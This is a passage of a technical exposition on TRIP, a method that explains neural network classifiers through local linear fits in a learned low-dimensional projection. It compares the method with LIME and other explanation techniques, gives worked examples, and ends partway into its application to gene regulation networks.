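For matrix inputs, Maruhashi and colleagues have to alternate between several fits, but for plain lists of features there is a closed form. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = h̄ − gᵀz̄, where the bars mark averages weighted by πₘ. Substituting this and setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives

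g = V⁻¹ Σₘ πₘ(zₘ − z̄)(hₘ − h̄), where V = Σₘ πₘ(zₘ − z̄)(zₘ − z̄)ᵀ

With a single axis, the fitted slope is the weighted covariance of the coordinate and the output, divided by the weighted variance of the coordinate. With two axes, V is a two-by-two matrix, so the fit takes almost no computation.

V is invertible only if the neighbours spread out in every direction of the subspace. If they all lie on a straight line, their outputs show how h changes along the line but not across it. The spiral data come close to this case because the nearest samples of the same class lie along a curve, so a small σ leaves the slope across the curve poorly determined.

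Real samples can be used as neighbours because the subspace has few dimensions. Suppose the coordinates are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the sample being explained is at the centre. With σ = 1, the average weight of a training sample is 3^(−k/2) for k coordinates. In two dimensions that is one third, so 220 training samples have a total weight of about 73. In 100 dimensions the average weight is about 10⁻²⁴, so no training sample counts as a neighbour.

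### How the fit differs from LIME

Maruhashi and colleagues describe their fit as almost the same as LIME, except that it works on projected data. The samples also differ, because LIME generates its own. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses LIME's default version for tables of numbers, which works as follows.

1. Divide the range of each feature into four bins with equal numbers of training samples.
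2. Make up 5,000 samples. For each feature, pick a bin at random and draw a value from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges.
3. Replace each made-up value by 1 if it falls in the same bin as the real sample's value, and by 0 otherwise.
4. Run the classifier on the made-up samples and fit a linear function of the zeros and ones to its outputs. A made-up sample that misses the real sample's bin in q features gets the weight exp(−q/(2ν²)), where the default width ν is √(0.75d).

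With the default width, the weight is always at least exp(−2/3), or about 0.51. Even a made-up sample that shares no bin with the real one counts about half as much as one that shares every bin, so the default fit is hardly local.

Garreau and von Luxburg show that, for a linear classifier, binning makes LIME's coefficient equal to the feature's true slope times the difference between the mean value in the sample's bin and the average of the other bins' means. The coefficient is therefore more like a contribution than a slope, and it can be zero for a feature that matters. In one of their experiments, with uniform training data and a sample in the middle of the range, changing from four bins to five brought all ten of LIME's coefficients for a linear function close to zero. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, argue that a model fitted to binary inputs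 does not truly approximate a classifier that takes continuous inputs.

TRIP's fit does not use bins. If h is linear and V has an inverse, the fitted slopes are exact at any width. Two samples with different coordinates can get different explanations, whereas LIME gives the same explanation, apart from random variation, to all samples that fall in the same bins. TRIP's fit also uses no random sampling, so repeating it on the same model gives the same numbers. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, lists variation between repeated runs among LIME's known problems.

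Real samples also have realistic combinations of features. LIME draws each feature separately, so strongly correlated features become independent in the made-up data. If petal length and width rise together in real flowers, LIME will still combine long petals with very narrow ones. The network was not trained on such flowers, and its outputs for them may be arbitrary. *ExplainReduce* (2025) similarly points out that adding random noise to a picture's pixels rarely produces anything like a natural image.

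The drawback is that the number of real samples is limited. LIME can generate another 5,000 samples at any time, while TRIP has only its training set, which may contain few samples near an unusual case. A compromise is to generate points directly in the subspace, where the network takes only k numbers as input. But points in the gaps between the data would bring back the problem of arbitrary outputs.

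### The gradient limit and the map back to features

To see what the fit estimates, write the network's output at a neighbour as

h(zₘ) = h(zₙ) + ∇h(zₙ)ᵀ(zₘ − zₙ) + rₘ

where the remainder rₘ comes from the curvature of h and grows with the square of the distance. Putting this into the closed form gives

g = ∇h(zₙ) + V⁻¹ Σₘ πₘ(zₘ − z̄)rₘ

The constant drops out because the weighted deviations from z̄ sum to zero, and the linear term returns the gradient exactly. The last term is the error. In a neighbourhood of radius σ, the remainder is of order σ², the deviations are of order σ, and V divides by a quantity of order σ², so the error is of order σ. It vanishes as σ shrinks if the training samples become dense enough that the sample still has neighbours in all directions. If the neighbours lie symmetrically around the sample, the leading part of the error cancels and the rest is of order σ².

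At a width that is not small, the fit returns an average of gradients. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove this for neighbours drawn from a normal distribution around the sample, all with equal weight. With unlimited neighbours, the slopes of the linear fit equal the gradient averaged over the same distribution. The proof uses Stein's lemma, which states that for a normal variable a with covariance matrix Σ,

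Σ⁻¹cov(a, f(a)) = E[∇f(a)]

The left side is the least-squares slope and the right side is the average gradient, an explanation method known as SmoothGrad. Han and colleagues add that SmoothGrad approaches the plain gradient as the distribution narrows.

The weights πₘ have the shape of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ/√2, so the theorem also applies to TRIP if the training samples are spread evenly around the sample being explained. The fit then averages the gradient of h over that distribution.

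In the limit, w = Cg becomes C∇h(Cᵀx), which by the chain rule is the gradient of the whole classifier f(x) = h(Cᵀx) with respect to the features. Mapping the slopes back adds no further approximation, so all the error comes from g.

The earlier argument that rotating the axes leaves w unchanged assumed that the local coefficients rotate with the axes. They do, because a rotation preserves distances between coordinates and so leaves every weight πₘ the same. Stretching an axis would change the distances and therefore the weights. Maruhashi and colleagues noted in 2026 that rotation also leaves the contributions unchanged in their version for causal graphs.

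### A worked example

Take three features and two axes, (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Both have length one and they are at right angles. Let the classifier's logit be

h(z) = z₁² + 0.5z₂ − 1.5

and let the sample be x = (1, 0.5, 2). Its coordinates are z₁ = 0.6 · 1 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 1 and z₂ = 2, and its logit is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. The gradient of h is (2z₁, 0.5), so in the limit of a small width, g = (2, 0.5). Mapping back gives w = 2 · (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.5 · (0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6, 0.5).

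| Feature | Value | Coefficient | Contribution from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Sum | | | 3.0 |

The second feature has the largest coefficient and the smallest contribution, because its value is only 0.5 from the reference.

The contributions sum to 3.0, but the logit rises by 2.0 between the reference and the sample, from −1.5 to 0.5, so they do not satisfy completeness. The extra 1.0 comes from the squared term. Its slope at z₁ = 1 is 2, and applying that slope over the distance from 0 to 1 gives 2, although z₁² rises by only 1. Integrated gradients and SHAP avoid this gap by construction.

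The gap depends on how far away the reference is. If z₁ differs by δ between the sample and the reference, the tangent overstates the change in z₁² by δ². With the reference (0.5, 0.25, 2), where z₁ is 0.5, the contributions are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which sum to 1.0, while the logit rises by only 0.75. The contributions always sum exactly to the change in the fitted linear function, but how well they describe the classifier depends on how close h is to linear between the sample and the reference. An average sample used as the reference can lie well outside the region of the fit.

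### Choosing the kernel width

A narrow fit has few neighbours, while a wide one averages over regions where the classifier behaves differently. In practice, the neighbours also often lie to one side of the sample. Suppose the only points along the first axis of the worked example are z₁ = 0, 0.5 and 1, the last being the sample itself. The squared term is then 0, 0.25 and 1. With equal weights, the best line has a slope of 1, half the true slope of 2. Kernel weights only partly correct this, raising the slope to 1.10 at σ = 1 and 1.40 at σ = 0.5. As σ shrinks further, the slope approaches 1.5, the slope of the line between the sample and its nearest neighbour, so shrinking σ without adding neighbours never reaches the true gradient.

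Most samples have more neighbours on the side facing the centre of the data. Suppose the coordinates follow independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying this distribution by the kernel weights gives another normal distribution, with its centre at

2zₙ/(2 + σ²)

The fit thus averages the gradient around a point closer to the mean than the sample is. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) find a similar shift in a simplified version of LIME that weights made-up samples by their actual distance. For the sample at z = (1, 2), the fitted slope is 4/(2 + σ²) on the first axis and stays at 0.5 on the second.

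| σ | Slope on first axis | Contributions of features 1, 2, 3 | Total weight of 220 training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.40, 0.27, 1.00 | 64 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.80, 0.53, 1.00 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 1.07, 0.71, 1.00 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.99 | 1.19, 0.80, 1.00 | 0.09 |

The slopes and contributions are calculated for unlimited data, while the last column gives the average total weight for a training set the size of the one in the 2020 spiral test. At σ = 0.1, the slope is nearly right with unlimited data, but a typical training set of that size would have no neighbours to estimate it from. Feature 1 appears most important at widths below about σ = 0.63, and feature 3 at larger widths.

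Even the sign of a slope can depend on σ. If the coordinates had a mean of −1 instead of 0, a sample at z₁ = 0.3 would have a true slope of 0.6, but a fit with σ = 1 would give −0.27. Garreau and von Luxburg observed such sign changes when they varied LIME's width on a model trained on wine data. In LIME, a very small width also sends all the coefficients to zero, because the only made-up samples with non-negligible weight share all their bins with the real one. They recommend large widths for LIME, partly to avoid these effects. That advice does not apply to TRIP, which has no bins and is meant to describe a curved boundary locally.

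Agarwal and colleagues derive bounds on how many made-up neighbours a linear fit needs. For a fixed accuracy and a small standard deviation s of the neighbours, the bound can grow as fast as 1/s⁶. It also grows slightly faster than linearly with the number of inputs, which favours fitting in two coordinates over fitting in a hundred features. In their experiments, however, far fewer neighbours were enough, and the estimates settled faster in narrower neighbourhoods. Their method draws the same number of neighbours at any width, so it avoids the penalty shown in the table's last column. TRIP does not avoid it, so a narrow width is a greater disadvantage for TRIP than those experiments suggest.

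Maruhashi and colleagues used σ = 1.0 in all their 2020 plots of local coefficients and gave no rule for choosing it. Since σ is a distance in the subspace, how narrow a neighbourhood it gives depends on how spread out the data are there. The features have a standard deviation of one, but an axis that combines many correlated features can have a much larger spread, which makes σ = 1 a narrow neighbourhood. Setting σ separately for each sample, for example so that the total weight of the neighbours is always 20, is more comparable across datasets. The neighbourhoods then differ in size, so an explanation in a sparse region describes the classifier over a larger area than one in a dense region.

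The best width depends on the purpose. Han and colleagues prove that, unless the classifier is itself linear, a linear explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood always fits poorly in some other neighbourhood. The explanation's worst error there is at least as large as the worst error of the best single linear function for the whole input space. Someone who wants to know what a small change to an application would do needs a narrow fit, while someone comparing it with typical applications may prefer a wider one. In both cases, the coefficients can't be fully interpreted without the value of σ.

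### Exact slopes in ReLU networks

For networks made of ReLU units, there is a way to get local slopes without any kernel width. As long as no unit switches between outputting zero and passing its input on, the whole network up to the logits is a chain of linear steps, and a chain of linear steps is itself linear. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, turned this into a method called OpenBox. It runs the network on a sample, records which units are active, removes the inactive ones and multiplies the remaining weight matrices. The result is

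logits = Ŵz + b̂

and the equation holds exactly for every input that produces the same pattern of active units. Chu and colleagues prove that these inputs form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides, because each unit's state amounts to a linear inequality on the input.

Chu and colleagues apply the method to all the input features, but in TRIP one can apply it to h alone. The row of Ŵ for a class is then the exact g for that class's logit, and Cg gives the coefficient of each feature. With two axes, the regions are polygons in the plane. A network with one hidden layer of ten units, the layer size Maruhashi and colleagues used, divides the plane with at most ten lines into at most 56 regions, each with a single set of coefficients.

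Deeper networks can have many more regions, but far fewer than the number of possible on-off patterns. One of Chu and colleagues' networks had two inputs and 22 hidden units, which allow about 4 million patterns, but its 20,000 training samples produced only 266. Two small networks for classifying pictures of clothing each had 1,024 possible patterns, of which 78 occurred in one network and 23 in the other.

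Chu and colleagues also compared OpenBox with LIME on 600 test pictures for each of the two clothing networks. OpenBox reproduced the networks' predictions exactly, as it must. LIME's linear models came fairly close for ankle boots versus bags but were far off for coats versus pullovers, which are harder to distinguish. OpenBox gave about half the pictures exactly the same coefficients as their nearest neighbours, while LIME's coefficients for neighbouring pictures were consistently less similar. This second comparison favours OpenBox because its coefficients are constant within each region, whether or not a person would find them informative.

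Exact slopes can still be a poor summary because they jump at the border between two regions, and that border may lie just beyond the sample. For example, a single ReLU unit with input z has slope 0 at z = −0.1 and slope 1 at z = 0.1. When the data are evenly spread, a fit with σ = 0.71 averages the slope over a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5, which gives 0.42 and 0.58. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the averaged gradient changes between two samples by at most the distance between them times G/(2s), where G is the steepest slope of the function and s is the standard deviation. In this example, the limit is 0.2 and the actual change is 0.16. A wider fit is steadier but describes the function at the sample less exactly.

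### Logits or probabilities

The fit can use either the logit or the probability as the network's output. With two classes and in the small-width limit, using the probability p multiplies every coefficient by p(1 − p), the derivative of p with respect to the logit. In the worked example, the logit of 0.5 gives p = 0.62 and a factor of 0.235, which shrinks the coefficients from (1.2, 1.6, 0.5) to (0.28, 0.38, 0.12).

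Raising the third feature from 2 to 13 increases the logit to 6 and p to 0.998. The logit's coefficients stay the same because z₁ has not changed and the second axis enters linearly. But the factor falls to 0.0025, so the coefficients for the probability become (0.0030, 0.0039, 0.0012), about 95 times smaller than before. These small values are correct, since no small change to this sample would affect the probability much, but they do not mean that the features were unimportant to the decision.

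With two classes and a narrow fit, the coefficients have the same order and signs on both scales, so the choice of scale matters mainly when comparing samples. With a wide fit to probabilities, the direction of the coefficient vector can also differ. When the classifier is confident about a sample, the probability barely changes close to it, so the fitted slopes depend mostly on the neighbours nearest the decision boundary.

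With more than two classes, the gradient of the probability of class c is

∇p_c = p_c(∇s_c − Σⱼ pⱼ∇sⱼ)

where sⱼ is the logit of class j. The probabilities now change the direction of the gradient as well as its size. Logits have a different problem: adding the same function to all of them leaves every probability unchanged but alters every logit's slopes. The difference between two logits does not have this problem, because the added function cancels. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so its coefficients explain why the classifier prefers one class to the other.

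Maruhashi and colleagues fit the local model to the network's "prediction" but do not specify whether they mean its logits or its probabilities. Their results for the Wine data suggest probabilities. The network they chose for these data had no hidden layer, so its logits were linear in the coordinates, with the same slopes for every wine. Yet they report large local coefficients for wines near the boundaries, as a fit to probabilities would produce. If so, the lengths of the arrows they draw for the coefficients partly reflect how uncertain the classifier is about each wine.

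LIME also explains the probability of a class with a linear function, which can leave the range from 0 to 1. Chu and colleagues found this in some of LIME's local predictions. It also happens in the worked example, where the contributions from zero sum to 0.71 on the probability scale. Subtracting them from the sample's probability of 0.62 gives −0.08 at the reference, where the classifier's actual probability is 0.18. The logit is usually the safer choice for contributions, because they have to cover the whole distance to a reference.

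### Reporting the quality of the fit

The usual measure of a fit is R², the share of the weighted variance in the outputs that the linear function reproduces. A low R² means that the classifier is curved within the neighbourhood, but the slopes can be wrong even when R² is high. The equally weighted fit to z₁ = 0, 0.5 and 1 has an R² of 0.92, but its slope is half the true one. The fit with σ = 1 in the table of widths has a lower R² of 0.75 and a better slope of 1.33. R² measures agreement over all the neighbours, which may lie mostly to one side of the sample.

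One can check the fit directly by comparing its output at the sample with the network's. When σ = 1, the fitted logit is 0.72, while the network's is 0.5. Garreau and von Luxburg show that LIME generally has such an error even when the classifier is linear, because LIME replaces the feature values with bins. In TRIP, there would be no error if h were linear, so any gap is due to curvature.

One can also easily compare g with the gradient ∇h(zₙ), which backpropagation computes exactly for any network. If the two agree, the neighbourhood is small enough for the coefficients to describe the classifier at the sample. Otherwise, the coefficients describe an average over the surroundings, and repeating the fit at half and double the width shows how much they depend on the width. Another way to get such an average is to compute the gradient of h at many points around zₙ and take the mean. Agarwal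 and colleagues found that this needed fewer points than a linear fit to become stable.

A poor fit can look perfect when there are few neighbours. With two axes, the linear function has three adjustable numbers, so it passes exactly through any three points that do not lie on a line, and R² is then 1 whatever the network does between them. Han and colleagues recommend testing the linear function on neighbours not used in the fit, which they say LIME's implementations do not do. For TRIP, one can hold back some training samples near zₙ or run h on new points in the subspace. One should also report the neighbours' total weight with the test error, because a total of 2 or 3 leaves almost nothing to test with.

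The completeness gap also matters for contributions. It can be large even when the fit around the sample is excellent, because none of the other checks extends to the reference.

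## Reading the plots and the feature coefficients

A whole TRIP model with two axes fits on one page. Maruhashi and colleagues plot each sample as a point at its two coordinates. Contour lines behind the points connect places where the network gives the same probability for a certain class. An arrow at each point shows that sample's local coefficients g, with the slope along the first axis as its horizontal component and the slope along the second as its vertical component.

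An arrow points in the direction in which the fitted output rises fastest, and its length is the rise per unit of movement. The output falls at the same rate in the opposite direction and doesn't change at right angles to the arrow. In a narrow fit, each arrow should therefore cross the contour beneath it at right angles, if the plot uses the same scale on both axes. If an arrow clearly crosses at another angle, the fit has averaged over an area where the contours bend. If the fit uses probabilities, arrows are short where the classifier is confident.

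A feature's loadings on the two axes also form an arrow, and raising the feature by one unit moves any sample by exactly that arrow. The feature's mapped-back coefficient is the dot product of its loading arrow and the sample's arrow, so it is positive when the two point in roughly the same direction and negative when they point in roughly opposite directions. For example, if a sample's arrow is (0.3, −0.1) and a feature's loadings are (0.2, 0.5), the coefficient is 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.01. Raising the feature moves the sample a long way, but the coefficient is small because the movement is almost along a contour.

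Each class needs its own plot because the network outputs one probability per class, each with its own contours and slopes. But the probabilities sum to one everywhere, so if the arrows describe probabilities, a sample's arrows from all the plots sum to zero. With only two classes, one plot is enough because the second would show the same arrows reversed.

### Which way to turn the axes

Training determines the plane but not the orientation of its axes, so Maruhashi and colleagues choose a rotation afterwards. For plain lists of features, they put the normalised coordinates of all the samples into a matrix and use its left singular vectors as the new directions. This amounts to PCA within the plane, so the first plotted axis is the direction in which the projected samples vary most, and the plotted coordinates are uncorrelated. They choose the rotation without using the network, so the first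 axis may not be the one that matters most for the classification.

As shown earlier, rotation changes the loadings and the local coefficients but not the mapped-back coefficients. In the example with axes (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and local coefficients (2, 0.5), turning the axes by 45 degrees gives (0.42, 0.57, 0.71) and (−0.42, −0.57, 0.71), and the local coefficients become (1.77, −1.06). The third feature, which loaded on only one axis, now loads equally on both, and the slope along the second axis has changed sign. But the third feature's mapped-back coefficient is still 0.71 · 1.77 − 0.71 · 1.06 = 0.5, and the other two are still 1.2 and 1.6.

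Giving an axis a name such as "acidity" based on its loadings is risky. If the samples vary about equally in all directions of the plane, a few extra samples can rotate the plotted axes by a large angle. Singular vectors also have arbitrary signs, so two runs can produce mirror images of the same plot.

Maruhashi and colleagues (2026) suggested that, with more than two axes, one can plot the coordinates in pairs and also inspect the loadings and contributions. A sample's probability then depends on coordinates that the plot does not show, so drawing contours requires fixing those coordinates at some value.

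### Two worked datasets

Maruhashi and colleagues illustrate the plots with two small datasets. Iris has 150 flowers of three species, with four measurements each, and Wine has 178 wines in three classes, with 13 measurements each. The most accurate TRIP model had two hidden layers and λ = 0.00001 for Iris, and no hidden layer and λ = 0.0001 for Wine. With standardised features, the average squared length of a sample equals the number of features, so the reconstruction penalty could add at most 0.00004 to the loss for Iris and 0.0013 for Wine. The axes therefore depended almost entirely on the prediction loss.

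In the Iris plots, the species Versicolor and Virginica lie very close together, and most of their arrows point in nearly the same direction. In terms of the original features, that direction corresponds to larger petals and smaller sepals for Virginica. The method itself produces some of this agreement, because nearby samples share most of their neighbours and therefore have similar local fits.

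Maruhashi and colleagues take this to mean, "roughly speaking", that Virginica has larger petals and smaller sepals than Versicolor. The data contradict the part about sepals. Virginica sepals are longer on average (about 6.6 cm, compared with 5.9 cm) and slightly wider. A coefficient describes the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed. The arrows thus mean that, of two flowers with equal petals, the one with smaller sepals gets a higher score for Virginica, so the score depends on how large the petals are relative to the sepals.

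For Wine, the large arrows near each boundary also point in almost the same direction. Maruhashi and colleagues list the changes that would move a class 2 wine near a boundary into one of the other classes.

| Measurement | Class 2 to class 1 | Class 2 to class 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour intensity | Higher | Higher |
| Proline | Higher | Higher |
| Alcohol | Higher | Higher |
| Ash | Higher | Higher |
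| Hue | Lower | Lower |
| Alcalinity of ash | Lower | Not listed |
| Flavanoids | Not listed | Lower |

Five of the seven measurements move the same way in both cases, so they separate class 2 from the other two classes combined. The remaining two, alcalinity of ash and flavanoids, indicate which of those classes the wine would join. Maruhashi and colleagues write that the values "must" change in these directions, which is too strong. The classifier's output depends only on two weighted sums, so a large enough rise in alcohol alone could move a wine across the boundary if alcohol's loadings point that way. The arrow shows the most efficient combination of changes, but other combinations could also move the wine across.

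The Wine model shows little about nonlinearity because it has no hidden layer. It is a softmax regression, which gives each class one fixed weight per feature. Only the differences between the classes' weights affect the probabilities, and three classes have just two independent differences. Two axes can therefore represent any three-class softmax regression without loss, however many features it has. One could read the table's entries directly from the weights, without a local fit. The arrows agree because, where only two classes have appreciable probability, the gradient always points along the difference between their weights.

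Iris is also a fairly easy test. TRIP reached high accuracy there even without a hidden layer, and the arrows agree, which suggests that the boundary between Versicolor and Virginica is nearly straight. Both examples show how to read the plots, but neither has a boundary that requires local coefficients.

### Why the contours are exact

A decision map is a picture of a classifier's regions. Wang (2025), in *Enhanced Decision Maps for Exploring Classification Models*, starts with the simple case of a network with two input features. Each pixel then corresponds to exactly one possible input, and its colour shows the class the network assigns to that input. With more features, the usual method has three steps.

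1. Project the samples to the plane, often with a nonlinear method.
2. Train an inverse projection, which turns any point of the plane into a made-up sample with all the features.
3. Run the classifier on the made-up sample for each pixel, and colour the pixel with the result.

Infinitely many inputs could belong at each pixel, and the inverse projection picks one. Wang tested how this affects the map by applying three methods to artificial data with three features and six clusters. The samples they generated all lay on a curved surface, so the map showed only where that surface crossed the classifier's boundaries. One boundary between two classes was missing because the surface never reached it. The same thing happened with real images of handwritten digits. Wang estimated that the images vary in about 20 dimensions, but the samples generated by two of the methods varied in only two dimensions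 almost everywhere.

The resulting map can make a good classifier look inaccurate. In *ShapDBM*, Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026) trained a network that recognised digits in photographs of house numbers with 95.3% accuracy. On an ordinary decision map, only 25.3% of the samples lay in a zone coloured for their predicted class. Projecting the samples' Shapley values instead of their pixels raised the figure to 85.4%, but took about 21 hours of computing. Shapley values worked less well on photographs of four kinds of object, where neither type of map reached 50% even though the network's accuracy was 89.9%.

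*LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the user move the surface. Its network learns 16 extra numbers for each sample to capture the information that the projection loses. The user picks a place on the map and a target sample, then uses a slider to pull the surface at that place towards the target. The user can reach more of the data space this way, but each slider position still shows only one surface.

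TRIP avoids the problem because its network takes only the two coordinates as input. All inputs with the same coordinates get the same probabilities, so the value at a pixel is correct for every one of them. There is no need to pick a representative, and no sample can land on the wrong side of a contour. Training on two features and dropping the rest also gives an exact map, as Wang does with an example from the scikit-learn library that uses two of the four Iris measurements. TRIP's map is just as exact but uses all four.

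The contours represent the classifier exactly, but its predictions may still be wrong. In parts of the plot with no samples nearby, the contours show how the network happens to extrapolate.

### When the map itself needs explaining

Many plots of high-dimensional data come from nonlinear methods such as t-SNE and UMAP, which place similar samples close together in the plane. These methods have no loadings, so even a reader who knows which way a point would have to move to change class can't tell which features would move it that way.

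Linear maps do not have this difficulty. *Local Explanation of Dimensionality Reduction* (Bardos, Mollas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of PCA on the Iris dataset, where petal length has a weight of 0.856 on the first component and sepal width has a weight of −0.084. For nonlinear maps, the paper proposes LXDR, which explains a map in the way LIME explains a classifier. LXDR runs a sample's neighbours through the map and fits one linear regression for each output coordinate. In a test that treated PCA as a black box, LXDR recovered PCA's weights almost exactly. But LXDR needs a map that accepts new samples, and t-SNE does not accept them.

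In one example, Bardos and colleagues explain a prediction made from projected data much as TRIP does, but they multiply each slope by the sample's coordinate before mapping the products back to the features. This does not give the features' contributions. In the earlier example with three features, the slopes are (2, 0.5) and the coordinates are (1, 2), so the products are (2, 1), which map back to 1.2, 1.6 and 1.0. Mapping the slopes back first and then multiplying by the features' own values gives the correct contributions, which are 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0.

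*FADEx* (Meneses, Ortigossa et al., 2026) removes the need for new samples. It uses the positions the map has already given to a sample's neighbours, and fits a linear function from differences in the features to differences in position. The slopes form a matrix J with two rows and one column per feature. Each column is an arrow that shows where the sample would move if that feature rose slightly. The largest singular value of J measures how much the map stretches the neighbourhood, and a value below 1 means that the map shrinks it.

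On artificial data with three clusters, each shifted in four known features, FADEx's importance scores identified the right four features for each cluster. The stretching measure was less consistent. For t-SNE, its correlation with a direct comparison of distances before and after mapping ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 across seven datasets. Meneses and colleagues note that the method requires a locally smooth map. With more than 50 features, it first applies PCA to each neighbourhood, and the explanation is worse if that step distorts the neighbourhood.

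For TRIP, the matrix J would be Cᵀ at every sample, so the feature arrows would be the loading arrows described above everywhere in the plot, and both singular values would equal 1. An explanation of a t-SNE plot, by contrast, is an estimate that applies only near one sample, and it explains only that sample's position. To explain a classifier's decision, one would still have to estimate how the class changes across the plot and combine that estimate with the explanation of the position.

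### How the arrows and coefficients mislead

The coefficients in the Wine table don't show what causes a wine to belong to a class. The three classes are grape varieties, so adding proline to a bottle changes only the classifier's output, not the grapes that went into the wine. The same caution applies to maps. Meneses and colleagues found that, in a UMAP plot of breast tumours, raising a feature called area error would move borderline cases towards the malignant group. That result describes how the map places its points, but it doesn't show what makes a tumour malignant. A feature can also have a coefficient without differing between the classes, since a suppressor variable gets its weight by cancelling noise in other features.

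Maruhashi and colleagues standardised every feature, so each coefficient gives the change in output per standard deviation of that feature, and the features could rank differently in their original units. Standard deviations also vary between datasets, so a coefficient of 0.3 can correspond to a different physical change in another collection of wines.

An arrow can also mislead when followed too far from its starting point. A line fitted to probabilities can leave the range from 0 to 1, as it did in the earlier worked example, and the arrow's direction can be wrong further away. For example, shrinking the petals of a Virginica flower first moves it towards Versicolor, then past it towards Setosa. The arrow's tip does not mark where the flower would end up, and its drawn length depends on the scale that the plot's maker chose.

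An arrow in the plot for class 1 compares class 1 with all the other classes together. Suppose a sample has probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for classes 1, 2 and 3, and the slopes of the three logits are (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 3). The arrow for class 1 is then (0.24, −0.24), which points down as much as it points right. Moving down doesn't change the odds of class 1 against class 2, because the difference between their logits has slopes (1, 0). The arrow points down only because moving that way lowers the probability of class 3. Reading the arrow as a comparison of class 1 with class 2 alone is therefore a mistake, though a harmless one near a boundary where the third class has almost no probability, as is likely between Versicolor and Virginica. Elsewhere, it is better to fit the difference between the two logits and draw the arrow from that fit.

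## Matrix and network inputs: the gene regulation studies

Some samples are tables of relationships rather than lists of features. A gene network, for example, describes how strongly some genes (regulators) raise or lower the activity of others (targets). It forms a matrix W with one row per target and one column per regulator, where Wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge from regulator j to target i. Maruhashi and colleagues designed TRIP to take such a matrix as a single sample, and researchers have so far applied it mainly to gene networks from cancer cells.

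### One set of axes for each side

One could write all the entries of W in a long list and proceed as before. But the networks in these studies have 13,508 targets and 1,732 regulators, which makes 23.4 million possible edges, and every axis would need a loading for each. Maruhashi and colleagues instead learn one projection matrix for each side, C for the targets and D for the regulators, and compute

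U = CᵀWD

With two axes on each side, U is a two-by-two matrix, and C and D together hold 30,480 loadings. Each entry of U is a weighted sum of all the edges, so the projection is still linear. An edge's weight is its target's loading on one axis of C times its regulator's loading on one axis of D. The projection is less flexible than a projection of the long list, because one edge can't have a large weight unless other edges of the same two genes, or of genes with similar loadings, also have weight.

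Training hardly changes. The reconstruction of W is CUDᵀ, and the penalty is again the squared error. To update C, the method holds D fixed and uses WD in place of the sample. Sparse networks take little computation because zero entries drop out of the sums. In timing tests on random data, training time grew in proportion to the number of non-zero entries. A three-way table, such as targets by regulators by time, would need a third projection matrix.

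If the same variables appear on both sides, as in a causal graph where any variable may affect any other, Maruhashi and colleagues (2026) set D = C. The entries of U = CᵀWC then describe how the axes affect one another.

The neural network's first layer is also restricted. Normally, each unit has a separate weight for every entry of U. In TRIP, a unit has one list of weights for each side, g and h, and computes gᵀUh. With 50 axes per side, a unit needs 100 weights instead of 2,500. With two axes per side, it needs four either way, but the restriction still prevents it from computing some simple sums, such as u₁₁ + u₂₂.

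### From the local fit to a coefficient for each edge

The local surrogate has the same form as one of those units. Since h now stands for a list of slopes, let H be the neural network. Near a given sample,

H(U) ≈ b + gᵀUh

where g has one slope per target axis and h one per regulator axis. The neighbours' weights depend on their distance in U, as before. There is no closed-form solution, because g and h multiply each other, so Maruhashi and colleagues use alternating least squares:

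1. Choose a starting h and compute Uh for every neighbour. This is a short list of numbers, so ordinary weighted regression gives g and b.
2. Hold g fixed, compute Uᵀg for every neighbour, and fit h and b in the same way.
3. Repeat until the fit stops improving.

No step can make the fit worse, but the result may depend on the starting values.

Putting U = CᵀWD into the surrogate gives gᵀUh = (Cg)ᵀW(Dh). The coefficient of the edge from regulator j to target i is therefore (Cg)ᵢ(Dh)ⱼ, and the coefficients form the matrix CghᵀDᵀ, or CghᵀCᵀ in the square case. In an invented example, targets A and B have the values 0.6 and −0.2 in Cg, and regulators P and Q have the values 0.5 and 0.1 in Dh.

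| Edge | Coefficient | Weight in this sample | Contribution from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| P to A | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Q to A | 0.06 | 2 | 0.12 |
| P to B | −0.10 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Q to B | −0.02 | −1 | 0.02 |

Zero is a natural reference here because it means there is no edge. The edge with the largest coefficient is absent from this sample, so it contributes nothing.

P's coefficient is five times Q's for both targets. The ratio is the same because each coefficient is the product of a target value and a regulator value, so all targets share the same ranking of regulators, apart from sign. The coefficients therefore cannot represent a case where P matters only through A and Q only through B.

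The products also make the signs unstable. Reversing every sign in both g and h leaves the surrogate unchanged, so values of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for P fit exactly as well as −0.6 and −0.5. The loadings in C and D have the same ambiguity, so Maruhashi and colleagues rank genes only by the absolute size of their loadings. This ranking doesn't show whether a gene pushes the prediction up or down, but the coefficient of an edge does show a direction, because the two reversals cancel.

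A narrow fit approaches the gradient when the input is a plain list of features, but it may not when the input is a matrix. For example, the gradient of H(U) = u₁₁ + u₂₂ cannot be written as a product ghᵀ, as the surrogate requires. If the neighbours are spread evenly, the best surrogate reproduces only half the variance of the output, however narrow the fit. Backpropagation gives the exact gradient with respect to the edges, C(∂H/∂U)Dᵀ, without this restriction.

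### How the gene networks came about

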